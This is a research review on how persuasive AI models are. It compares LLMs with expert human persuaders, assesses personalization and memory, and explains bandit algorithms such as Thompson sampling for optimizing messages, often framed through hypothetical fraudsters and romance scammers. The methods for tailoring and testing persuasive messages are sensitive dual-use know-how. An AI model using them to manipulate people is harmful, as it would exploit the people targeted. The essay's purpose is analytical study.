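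More recent models have been much more persuasive than humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in all. A website matched each participant with a human or an LLM, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without revealing which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policy positions, and the median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the LLMs to rely on information, which had worked best in the 2025 study. People in the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

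The researchers tried to make the human competition strong. Besides 132 ordinary online workers, they recruited 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants; 56 elite debaters, including four world champions; and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters picked the ten positions they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and received a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI.

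| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) | Lead of the unrestricted AI (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, compared with an estimated 9.9 for the best individual human, a coached debater. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, while 24% to 34% did after talking to humans, depending on the group.

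Both effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The platform put the humans at one disadvantage by making them compose every message on the spot. It disabled copying and pasting and stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. A scammer, by contrast, can paste in answers prepared in advance.

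### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The debaters got no feedback on how persuasive they were until the second experiment, when 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have said at any point in that conversation. The debaters could also read the AI's instructions and practise by talking to it.

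The debaters' messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

This kind of coaching is a feedback loop that runs across many people, since the debaters used results from earlier conversations to improve later ones. But the experiment is weak evidence of how much such a loop can achieve. Each debater had only about 20 scored conversations to learn from, and it is hard to tell from one person's change of rating which argument caused it. The tool also combined feedback with practice and imitation of the AI, and there was no comparison group of debaters who returned without coaching.

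The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. So in the second experiment, the researchers also made some of the LLMs write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. LLMs follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day to bring the overall average close to the target.

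The restriction reduced the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

### Quantity or adaptation?

This suggests that the AI's lead came from the quantity of information it gave. The restricted AI held conversations about as long as the unrestricted one, 6.4 turns against 6.5, and could still respond to everything the person wrote. The main change was in volume, which fell from about 1,900 words and about 37 factual claims per conversation to about 350 words and about 12 claims, as calculated from the averages. If the AI had been winning because it responded better to people, it should have kept most of its lead.

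Other results from the same study are consistent with this. The restriction lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their sense of being understood by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Humans who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who said they had relied on facts.

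The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so the coached debaters were more persuasive per claim. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims and included the restricted AI, humans came out 1.4 points ahead of AI, just short of statistical significance (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 3.0). The debaters may have been better at choosing the right claim for the person they were talking to. They may equally have built better arguments around their claims, which requires no feedback.

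The experiment limited how much the AI could say but let it keep adapting, so it measured the effect of volume rather than the effect of adaptation. To measure the effect of adaptation, researchers would have to keep the volume the same and remove the adaptation, which this study did not do. They could, for example, give people a fixed text of 1,900 words or run a yoked control with full-length messages.

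The word limit may also have restricted adaptation. A persuader can answer several objections and still add something new in 294 words, but has room for only one objection in 55. Length and speed changed together, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the 92-second waits.

Making more claims and adapting to the listener may be substitutes. One explanation the researchers offer for why more claims persuade better is that the listener is more likely to hear one that convinces her. A persuader who makes 37 claims can cover most of the likely objections without knowing which one matters, while one who makes only five has to choose them well, and the listener's replies are the best guide. If this is right, feedback helps most when the persuader can say little, as with a human fraudster typing on a phone, and least when the persuader is an LLM that can send a page of text in a second.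 No experiment has tested this directly, but it would explain how debaters who made so few claims kept up with the restricted AI.

### Donations and signatures

All the evidence for quantity so far concerns attitudes, not behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment, which compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

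Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) came mostly from larger gifts, although the AI also persuaded more people to give something. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

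The AI followed one broad plan, to explain what individual donations achieve in practice, but it could adapt the details to each person. The experiment did not include an AI restricted to human length and speed, so it doesn't show whether volume was again responsible.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate page and enter a name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, talking to the LLM raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. In the second, with 9,950 participants and newer models, the increase was 19.7 points.

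Conversations that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. In the first experiment, attitudes shifted further where people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), but signing did not increase (−0.15). In the second, giving information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points.

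The low correlations are weak evidence that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated. The effects of the eight strategies on signing spanned only 7.5 points, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, much of that spread could be random variation, which can hide a real correlation. The poor result for information is harder to dismiss, because the researchers had planned in advance to test whether information worked differently for attitudes and behaviour.

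The case for supplying more facts may not extend to behaviour. Most of the increase in signing came from people who already supported a petition, whereas attitudes changed mostly among those who did not. Supporters don't need many more facts, but they may need encouragement to act. The best single strategy was to help people plan exactly when and how they would act, which raised signing by 21.2 points. The next best was to lead them through a series of growing commitments, which raised it by 20.6. Both strategies seem to leave more room for feedback than reciting facts does, since a persuader asking for a slightly bigger commitment needs to know what the person has already agreed to.

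One prompt in the petition study gave the model more freedom to adapt by describing the seven other strategies and letting it choose among them during the conversation. This prompt had the largest effect, 23.7 points, which was 2.5 points more than the best single strategy. The margin of error on a difference between two strategies is about 4 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the model was choosing tactics to suit each person. Participants rated how strongly they felt the effects each strategy was meant to produce, such as emotion or anticipated regret. Under the combined prompt, they rated nearly all of them highly. The model may have used many tactics on everyone, which a fixed script could also do. A comparison prompt that used the same tactics in a set order would help show whether choosing them for each person added anything.

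## Information about the individual

To choose the right claim for someone, a persuader needs to estimate what she believes, what worries her and how she will respond to the next message. He may have data about her before they speak, such as her age or how she votes. He can also learn from what she reveals as they talk and from notes he has kept of earlier conversations.

Only the last two involve feedback. Most experiments on personalization vary the first by giving some LLMs a profile of the person in advance, while all of the LLMs can respond to what the person writes. They therefore measure how much the profile adds for a persuader that can already adapt.

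### What the 64.4% figure means

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) is the best-known evidence that personal data help persuaders. In this experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 in what EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* describes as a simplified academic debate. The participants rated their agreement with the proposition beforehand and afterward. Some debaters, both human and AI, received basic facts about their opponent, such as gender, age, education and political affiliation.

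When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons in which the two were not equally persuasive. If they were equally persuasive overall, the figure would be 50%. The 64.4% matches the study's other main result, that debating this version of GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%), since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) is 0.644.

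The 64.4% figure is GPT-4's share of wins over humans in the comparisons that did not end in a tie. If half of all comparisons were ties, for example, GPT-4 would win about 32% of the total and lose about 18%. The figure is not the share of people who changed their minds. Gizmodo's *AI gets really good at debating when it knows who you are* also misreports it, describing GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive" than humans.

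More importantly, the comparison is with humans, so it combines the effect of the personal data with any advantage GPT-4 had without them. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant difference between the two because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal data raised the odds of higher agreement by 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to 127.6%, p = 0.07). Converted in the same way, that is a win rate of about 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

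### Larger and newer trials

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is much more precise. They tested three ways of personalizing a conversation. The simplest added the person's initial rating and her written explanation of her view to the LLM's instructions. The second trained the LLM on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details. The third gave all of these details to the reward model that picked each reply.

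On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a relative gain of about 5%. The 11 estimates ranged from −0.20 to 0.94. Some are imprecise, so a particular method could add more than a point, but the average can't be far from half a point. The four estimates that used a personalized reward model have a precision-weighted average of about 0.67 points, compared with about 0.36 for the other seven. That difference could easily be due to chance.

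In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified foods with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3, an LLM with downloadable weights. Depending on their group, the chatbot received people's demographics, their perception of the risks, both or neither. Across all four groups, average attitudes rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale.

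Only the chatbot that used both demographics and risk perceptions did significantly better than the generic one, by 0.193 points on that scale (p = 0.031). Demographics alone added 0.060 and risk perceptions alone 0.107, neither significantly. Xi and colleagues conclude that personalization works only when it combines the two kinds of information. But the two separate estimates add up to 0.167, close to the combined 0.193, so each kind might help a little on its own. The combined result would also no longer be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

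The combined gain is equivalent to about 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 6 points. This estimate is far bigger than the average found by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the interval is wide enough that the two results are compatible.

Jiang and colleagues gave their personalized chatbot an unusually full profile of each person, including a one-sentence self-portrait, measures of openness to change, answers to survey questions on related issues, and the person's written argument on the debate topic. On a five-point scale, people who debated the standard chatbot changed their ratings by 0.122 points more than people who read a static statement, and those who debated the personalized one changed theirs by 0.179 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures count movement in either direction, so they don't show whether people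 moved towards the chatbot's view.

Personal information may even have made the chatbot a weaker advocate. Its position shifted by an average of 1.48 points when it had the profile and 1.19 when it didn't, mostly towards the person's view. With about 80 people per group, this difference could be due to chance.

Personalization can also backfire when the arguments stay the same. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people that a fictional city was planning flood barriers and that experts recommended setting money aside for risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. It used the same prewritten arguments for everyone, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

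In a neutral tone, the version with analogies reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the plain version did (p = 0.033). In a warm tone, with praise and emojis, the analogies no longer weakened this effect. Neither the analogies nor the tone detectably changed people's decisions about the budget.

The assistant announced that it was using the person's background, which may have made the attempt to persuade obvious. The analogies also lengthened each answer by about 21 words without adding anything about the budget. The experiment therefore tests personal framing and provides little evidence about using personal information to choose a better argument.

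### When tailoring can pay

Choosing an argument for each person helps only if the best argument differs from person to person. Suppose a fraudster has two pitches for his fake fund, one about safety and one about high returns. In each of two towns, half the people are cautious and half are ambitious. The table gives invented effects in points.

| Audience | Safety pitch | Returns pitch |
| --- | --- | --- |
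| First town, cautious people | 4 | 2 |
| First town, ambitious people | 12 | 10 |
| Second town, cautious people | 10 | 4 |
| Second town, ambitious people | 6 | 12 |

In the first town, ambitious people are much easier to persuade, but everyone responds best to the safety pitch. Sending it to the whole town has an average effect of 8 points. Knowing who is cautious adds nothing, because the fraudster would send everyone the same pitch anyway.

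In the second town, either pitch sent to everyone also averages 8 points. But if the fraudster sends each person the pitch that suits her, the average is 11, so tailoring adds 3 points. In general:

Largest possible gain from tailoring = average effect when each person gets her own best message − average effect of the best single message

If people differ only in how persuadable they are, this gain is zero. Knowing who is more persuadable can still help a fraudster decide whom to spend time on, which is one use of scammers' screening questions, but it doesn't help him decide what to say.

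The gain also depends on how accurate the information is. If the fraudster correctly identifies only 70% of people in the second town, the average effect is 9.2 points and the gain shrinks from 3 points to 1.2. He doesn't need the information if he can fit both pitches into one message and the less suitable one doesn't reduce the message's effect. Everyone then hears the argument that works best on them, and the average is again 11 points.

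### Why the measured gains are small

The example suggests several explanations for the small gains, and the experiments give some evidence on each.

The personal data may have been too crude, as age and education may be poor guides to which argument will work on someone. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to a trait should fail if the person doesn't care about that trait, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. Research on advertising offers some support. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched people's psychological profiles.

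But crude data can't be the whole explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their LLMs each person's reasons for her view, which is close to what a persuader would most want to know, and still found a gain of less than a point.

An LLM might also fail to use the information it has. Before their main experiment, Wei and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 Turbo adapted its replies to people's emotions. Judges saw adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the model was given physiological signals and told to use them, but in only 2.8% when it was given the signals alone. A person's stated reasons are much easier to interpret than their heart rate, so this problem is probably smaller in the other studies. The personalized reward model also addressed the problem directly, because it was trained to predict what would persuade each person, but its estimated gains were still all below 1 point.

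Tailoring may also add little because generic LLM arguments are already so good, or because LLMs make so many claims that one will probably suit the person anyway. If this were the main reason, weaker LLMs should benefit more from personal data. The estimates from Hackenburg and colleagues show no sign of this. Without a reward model, personalization added about 0.1 points for open-source models that the researchers had trained only for general chat, and about 0.5 for commercial developers' more polished models. However, weaker models may also be worse at tailoring, which would hide any extra benefit.

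The generic chatbots could also learn about people during the conversation, which probably hides some of the value of personal information, especially in the study by Xi and colleagues. Every participant in that study began by telling the chatbot their main concerns about genetically modified foods. The generic version could therefore address those concerns from its first reply, and the profile may have added little new information.

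Adaptation during conversation could hide the benefit of tailoring, because even a generic persuader can learn from a person's replies. Single messages offer no replies to learn from, so if the hidden benefit were large, tailored messages should do much better than generic ones there. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle and colleagues, they did little or no better.

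The remaining possibility is that people respond to political arguments in much the same way, as in the first town. Hackenburg and colleagues favour this explanation of their result. It explains why tailoring adds little both in conversations and in single messages, and why even a person's own reasons don't help much. It only requires the best argument for a policy to be roughly the same for most people, even if some are easier to persuade than others.

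This seems the best explanation for the political results, but the evidence for it is indirect. A small gain could mean that the best argument hardly differs from person to person, or that nobody has yet found the information that predicts the differences. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning many arguments to people and checking whether the ranking of those arguments changes from one kind of person to another.

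People may differ more in what persuades them outside politics. One fraud victim might respond to a promise of companionship and another to a chance to pay off a debt, and either pitch could fail completely on the other person. Small gains in political experiments therefore don't show that personal information is of little use to a fraudster.

### Memory and intimate information

A persuader could learn much more from notes on earlier conversations than from a survey profile. Yazan and colleagues point out that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already store information about users and tailor their answers to it. A chatbot designed to persuade could also record which approaches have worked on a person.

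*MERIT* (2026) describes such a memory for selling insurance. After each conversation, an LLM writes a summary. The system also keeps an estimate of how persuadable the customer is, a record of how well logical, emotional and other strategies have worked on her, and a history of concessions. When a new conversation begins, the system retrieves the most relevant earlier ones. The record of strategies could help with the problem in the second town, because it shows which kind of message suits this customer. The estimate of persuadability could help the system decide when to press for a sale and when to give up.

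*MERIT* organises these memories by persona, a profile that represents a type of customer. Its design shows what a persuader could remember, but measuring how much remembering adds would require a trial with real people. It could extend the four weekly conversations that Carrillo and colleagues studied. One group would talk to an LLM with notes from their earlier sessions, and another to an LLM without any. A third group could serve as a yoked control and talk to an LLM with notes about another participant, although people would quickly notice if it got their job or children wrong.

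Researchers have done little work of this kind. A 2025 review by Hölbling and colleagues found only one study that explicitly personalized an LLM's persuasion, and most of the studies it covered used one-off scenarios, such as rating a single message. Newer experiments have added conversations and richer profiles, but they still rely mainly on what people are willing to tell a stranger in a survey.

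A romance scammer may spend weeks learning about a victim's divorce and savings, when she feels lonely, and whom she asks for advice. These facts are directly relevant to whether she will send money and who might stop her. They could also help the scammer avoid lies she could check. No experiment described here gave persuaders comparable information, so the half-point gain from political profiles is a poor guide to how much such information would help them.

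It would be difficult to separate the value of that information from the value of the relationship. Someone may come to trust a stranger because she has confided in him for a month, whether or not he uses anything she said. The comparison with an LLM that forgets would help, because both groups would talk for the same number of weeks. But forgetting what someone has confided is likely to damage trust, so the trial might still overstate how much memory helps a persuader choose what to say.

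## Testing messages across many people

A record of how thousands of people responded to the same few messages can help a persuader with someone they have never met, while notes on one person help only with that person.

The simplest way to build such a record is an A/B test. The persuader sends version A to one random group and version B to another, then uses the more successful version for everyone else. Suppose a charity has 100,000 addresses and two appeals. Unknown to the charity, 5% of people would give after reading appeal A and 6% after reading appeal B. If it tests each appeal on 8,150 people, it will almost certainly pick B, and the remaining 83,700 people will make about 840 more gifts than if they had read A. The charity loses about 80 gifts during the test because half of the people in it receive the worse appeal.

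A bandit algorithm tries to send fewer people the worse message by favouring the better one as soon as the evidence starts to point towards it. Early evidence is often wrong, so an algorithm that always sends whichever message is ahead may drop a good one after a single unlucky result.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a bandit algorithm that deals with this problem by guessing at random, within limits set by the evidence. For each message, it counts the successes S and failures F so far. It then uses a Beta distribution to represent how plausible each possible response rate x is, given those counts:

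plausibility of x ∝ x<sup>S</sup>(1 − x)<sup>F</sup>

Statisticians write this as Beta(S + 1, F + 1), and its average is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2). *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) starts every option at Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The full algorithm takes up six lines in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). For each new person, it does the following:

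1. Draw one random number from each message's Beta distribution.
2. Send the message with the highest draw.
3. Observe whether the person responds.
4. Add 1 to that message's S if she does, or to its F if she doesn't.

Each draw is a guess at the message's underlying response rate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) stresses that a draw is not a simulated response. The table shows three messages being tested across six people, with invented draws and replies.

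| Person | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Message sent | Reply | New distribution for that message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.48 | A | yes | Beta(2, 1) |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.22 | B | no | Beta(1, 2) |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.90 | C | no | Beta(1, 2) |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.39 | A | no | Beta(2, 2) |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.12 | B | yes | Beta(2, 2) |
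| 6 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.29 | B | yes | Beta(3, 2) |

B now has the highest average, at 0.60, followed by A at 0.50 and C at 0.33. An algorithm that always sends the message with the highest average would send B to the seventh person. Thompson sampling has a 55% chance of sending her B, a 32% chance of sending A and a 13% chance of sending C. These are also the probabilities that each message is the best of the three, given the six results and the flat starting point.

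The algorithm tries message C again because a single failure is weak evidence. As results accumulate, the draws vary less. Draws average 0.50 both for a message with one reply from two people and for a message with 100 replies from 200 people, but 95% of them fall between 0.09 and 0.91 for the first message and between 0.43 and 0.57 for the second. A message that has done badly with hundreds of people therefore almost never gets the highest draw, and the algorithm stops sending it.

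Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, which is the number of successes it loses compared with sending the best message every time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* shows that when Thompson sampling is used with K messages and T people, its expected regret is at most a constant times √(KT ln T). If the number of people rises from 100 to 10,000, the bound on the average loss per person falls about sevenfold. The bound also rises with the number of messages, so a persuader testing more messages needs more people to keep the same bound per person.

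### What campaigns gain from testing

Testing is worthwhile only if some messages are better than others and the persuader can't tell which ones in advance. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on both points. It covers 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 video ads or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in Swayable, but the team analysed every experiment that met its criteria, so the company could not have hidden the failures.

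The average ad raised support by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidential one, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the ads' true effects were about 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the first of these from the 1.5 in the article's text.) An ad one standard deviation above average was therefore about 50% more persuasive than the average ad, though the absolute difference was small.

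The ads' features were poor predictors of which ads would work. Assistants rated each ad on characteristics such as tone, messenger, the emotions it appealed to and whether it offered new facts. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one characteristic had a significant effect in the same direction every time. The features that predicted success in 2018 mostly failed to do so in 2020. Campaign professionals may predict an ad's success better than these features do, but this result gives them little reason to skip testing.

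How much a campaign gains from testing also depends on how accurately it can measure each ad. Suppose it makes ten ads, tests them all and runs the winner. If the true effects follow a bell curve, then:

expected gain over an average ad = 1.54 × τ²/√(τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, σ is the standard error of each estimate, and 1.54 is how many standard deviations the highest of ten random values lies above the mean, on average. In the 2020 presidential race, τ was 0.34 points. With perfect measurement, the best of ten ads would beat the average by 0.52 points. Each ad actually had about 700 viewers. If people's answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for what the campaign already knows about them, σ is 0.75 and the gain falls to 0.22 points. With ten times as many viewers, it would be 0.43. Much of the benefit of testing therefore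 goes to whoever can afford large samples.

Hewitt and colleagues reached the same conclusion by simulating whole campaigns. They assumed that advertising wins one vote per $200 without testing, that an ad costs $15,000 to make and that each test subject costs $2.50. After paying for the tests, a campaign with $1 million to spend gained about 1,600 votes on top of the 5,000 it would have won without testing, and one with $5 million gained about 15,200 on top of 25,000. The researchers also assumed that an ad's advantage in a survey shrinks in proportion when the ad runs on television, where effects are about a hundredth of the size. Nobody has tested that assumption directly.

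Campaigns in close races now routinely test their ads. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* reports that the company tested ads in 2025 for the "overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts. LLMs should make testing more attractive for written messages, because they can draft many versions at almost no cost. The main constraint is then getting people's responses, which a persuader who is already sending thousands of messages can collect without paying for a survey.

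### Learning which message suits whom

The best message overall may not be the best one for everybody. A contextual bandit learns which message suits which kind of person. The simplest version runs Thompson sampling separately for each kind, but ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 kinds, and most of them would contain too few people to learn from. Practical versions therefore usually fit a model such as:

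predicted response to message m = a<sub>m</sub> + b<sub>m1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>m2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

The x's describe the person, a<sub>m</sub> is the message's general appeal, and each b is how much a trait raises or lowers that appeal. The algorithm draws plausible values for all the a's and b's, predicts the person's response to each message, and sends the one with the highest prediction. It can learn that cautious people prefer the safety pitch without anyone suggesting that link beforehand.

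Ben Tappin and colleagues measured how much this kind of learning can add, using two separate phases instead of a bandit (MIT News, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). In the first phase, more than 23,000 people saw either basic information about a policy or one of many video ads about it. The policies were an immigration bill and universal basic income. The researchers trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best on whom. In the second phase, they randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to see basic information, a random ad, the best single ad or the ad the model picked for them.

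Targeting ads by one attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best ad. Targeting by more attributes, up to four, added nothing. The advantage of targeting varied widely between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign.

A 70% advantage seems much larger than the half-point gain from personalizing political conversations, partly because 70% is a relative figure and single ads have small effects. The choice of message probably also matters more for a finished video, because an ad can't add another argument if the first one fails, as an LLM in conversation can. Learning from real responses seems less likely to explain the difference, because the personalized reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used had also learned from responses and still added less than a point.

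Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, used a true contextual bandit for an honest purpose. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed people two sets of true and false posts about COVID-19 and asked which they would share. Between the sets, it gave them prompts meant to make them more careful. The researchers used a form of Thompson sampling to assign 4,761 people, in batches, to 40 combinations of warnings, tips, videos and other prompts. The algorithm was designed to raise a score that added half a point for each true post a person intended to share and subtracted one point for each false one.

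During this stage, adapting had little visible benefit. The average score was −0.445, and Offer-Westort and colleagues estimate that it would have been −0.456 if they had assigned the combinations with equal probability. The difference of 0.011 is far from significant (95% confidence interval −0.054 to 0.076). Each combination had only about 119 people on average, and they suggest that early results may have misled the algorithm before it had gathered more data.

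The researchers then tested the most promising options on 10,531 new people. A simple nudge to think about accuracy lowered intentions to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points, from 46.6%. A policy that used the first stage's data to choose among four messages for each person did no better, lowering them by 2.0 points. A policy that chose between only two messages, the nudge and a list of Facebook's tips for spotting misinformation, lowered them by 3.3 points, 1.0 point more than giving everyone the nudge (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.8). The researchers had not planned the two-message analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. But they plausibly explain that fewer options did better because adding options makes it more likely that a policy will be based on chance results instead of real preferences.

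### Bandits and LLM-written messages

LLMs make this problem worse because they can write a new message for every person, so no single message is sent often enough to show how well it works. One solution is for the bandit to choose a type of message and the LLM to write it, so that results accumulate for each type.

*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) tried this with messages encouraging exercise. Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, chose the type of message and an LLM wrote the text. People accepted these messages about as readily as messages from an LLM that also chose the type. But the bandit's choices were easier to monitor, and the LLM needed shorter instructions.

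*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and Islambouli, 2026) reports a similar result from a four-week study in which 54 people received daily messages about physical activity, produced in five ways. People rated LLM-written messages as substantially more helpful than templates, but adding a bandit to choose the persuasive technique did not raise those ratings. Without the bandit, the LLM relied heavily on a single technique, so the lack of improvement was not because it was already varying its techniques well.

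With 54 people over four weeks, the study had about 1,500 days of messages, or roughly 300 for each of the five techniques. A bandit algorithm can't learn much from that unless the techniques differ enormously, so a larger study might still find a benefit. Hofer and colleagues also found signs that people valued messages acknowledging what they had written. If so, responding to people's own words raised these ratings more than learning which technique to use.

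### Why one person provides too little data

It would be more worrying if a persuader could run such tests on a single target. Whether he can depends mainly on what he is counting. To tell two response rates apart, he needs roughly this many attempts with each message:

n = 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

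| Rates to tell apart | Attempts needed with each message |
| --- | --- |
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 40% and 60% | 98 |

The first row shows why the charity's test is so large. A charity with a hundred thousand addresses can easily make 16,300 attempts, but a persuader sending one person one message a day would need almost 45 years. She may decide only once whether to put her savings into a fund, which would leave the persuader with nothing to compare. But she might send dozens of replies in a day, so a persuader who measured replies instead could distinguish a 60% reply rate from a 40% one within a few weeks.

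A persuader can benefit from testing without reaching statistical significance, by using whichever message is ahead. Suppose he sends one person 26 messages, 13 of each kind, and breaks any tie with a coin flip. If the true rates are 5% and 6%, he picks the better message 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. If they are 40% and 60%, he picks it about 85% of the time.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are calculated as if each attempt were independent. One person's replies depend on her mood, how busy she is and everything the persuader said before. If he switches from flattery to advice and she replies more, the reason may be that she had a better week.

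The calculation leaves out the content of the replies. A fraudster learns more from "I lost money in the last crash" than from a hundred yes-or-no results, but he can use that sentence only because he already knows from other people how those who have lost money tend to react. The coached debaters, with about 20 scored conversations each, faced the same shortage of data.

### Borrowing from earlier targets

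A persuader can combine a little evidence about one person with a lot of evidence about others. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) describes a system that does this. Its 1,129 users wore activity monitors and had to connect them to a computer to upload their data. When someone hadn't done so for several days, the system emailed a reminder based on one of six persuasion principles, such as an appeal to authority or to what other people do. For each person, the system kept a Beta distribution for each message, drew a value from each distribution and sent the message with the highest value. The set of estimates for one person is her persuasion profile.

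For a new user, the profile starts from how well each message has worked on everyone else. If a message succeeds with a fraction μ of people in general, and k times in n attempts with this person, the new estimate is:

(k + Mμ)/(n + M)

M is the weight given to other people's results, measured in attempts. Suppose an appeal to authority works 70% of the time in general but has worked on one person only 3 times out of 10. If M is 10, other people's results count as 10 more attempts with 7 successes, so the estimate for her is (3 + 7)/(10 + 10), or 50%. If the appeal had worked on her 30 times out of 100, the estimate with the same M would be 34%, because her own results would outweigh everyone else's.

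In a six-month trial, Kaptein and van Halteren found that adapting to users' responses made reminders more effective. This evidence is valuable because they measured behavior in a commercial service rather than reported attitudes. But even one reminder a week would have given only 26 results per person, spread across the different messages, so the system must have depended heavily on what it had learned from other users.

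*Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes behavioural profiles from explicit ones, which come from questionnaires. In *Adaptive persuasive systems*, 73 people received text messages for two weeks to discourage snacking. Those whose messages matched their questionnaire profile reduced their snacking more than those who received random or deliberately mismatched messages. This suggests that people differ in what persuades them, but not that matching works better than sending everyone the single most effective message.

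The right value of M depends on how much people differ. If their response rates are spread around μ with standard deviation s, the variance of a Beta distribution gives M = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1. If μ is 50% and s is 5 percentage points, M is 99, so the persuader would need 99 results from this person before those results counted as much as everyone else's. If s is 25 points, he would need only 3.

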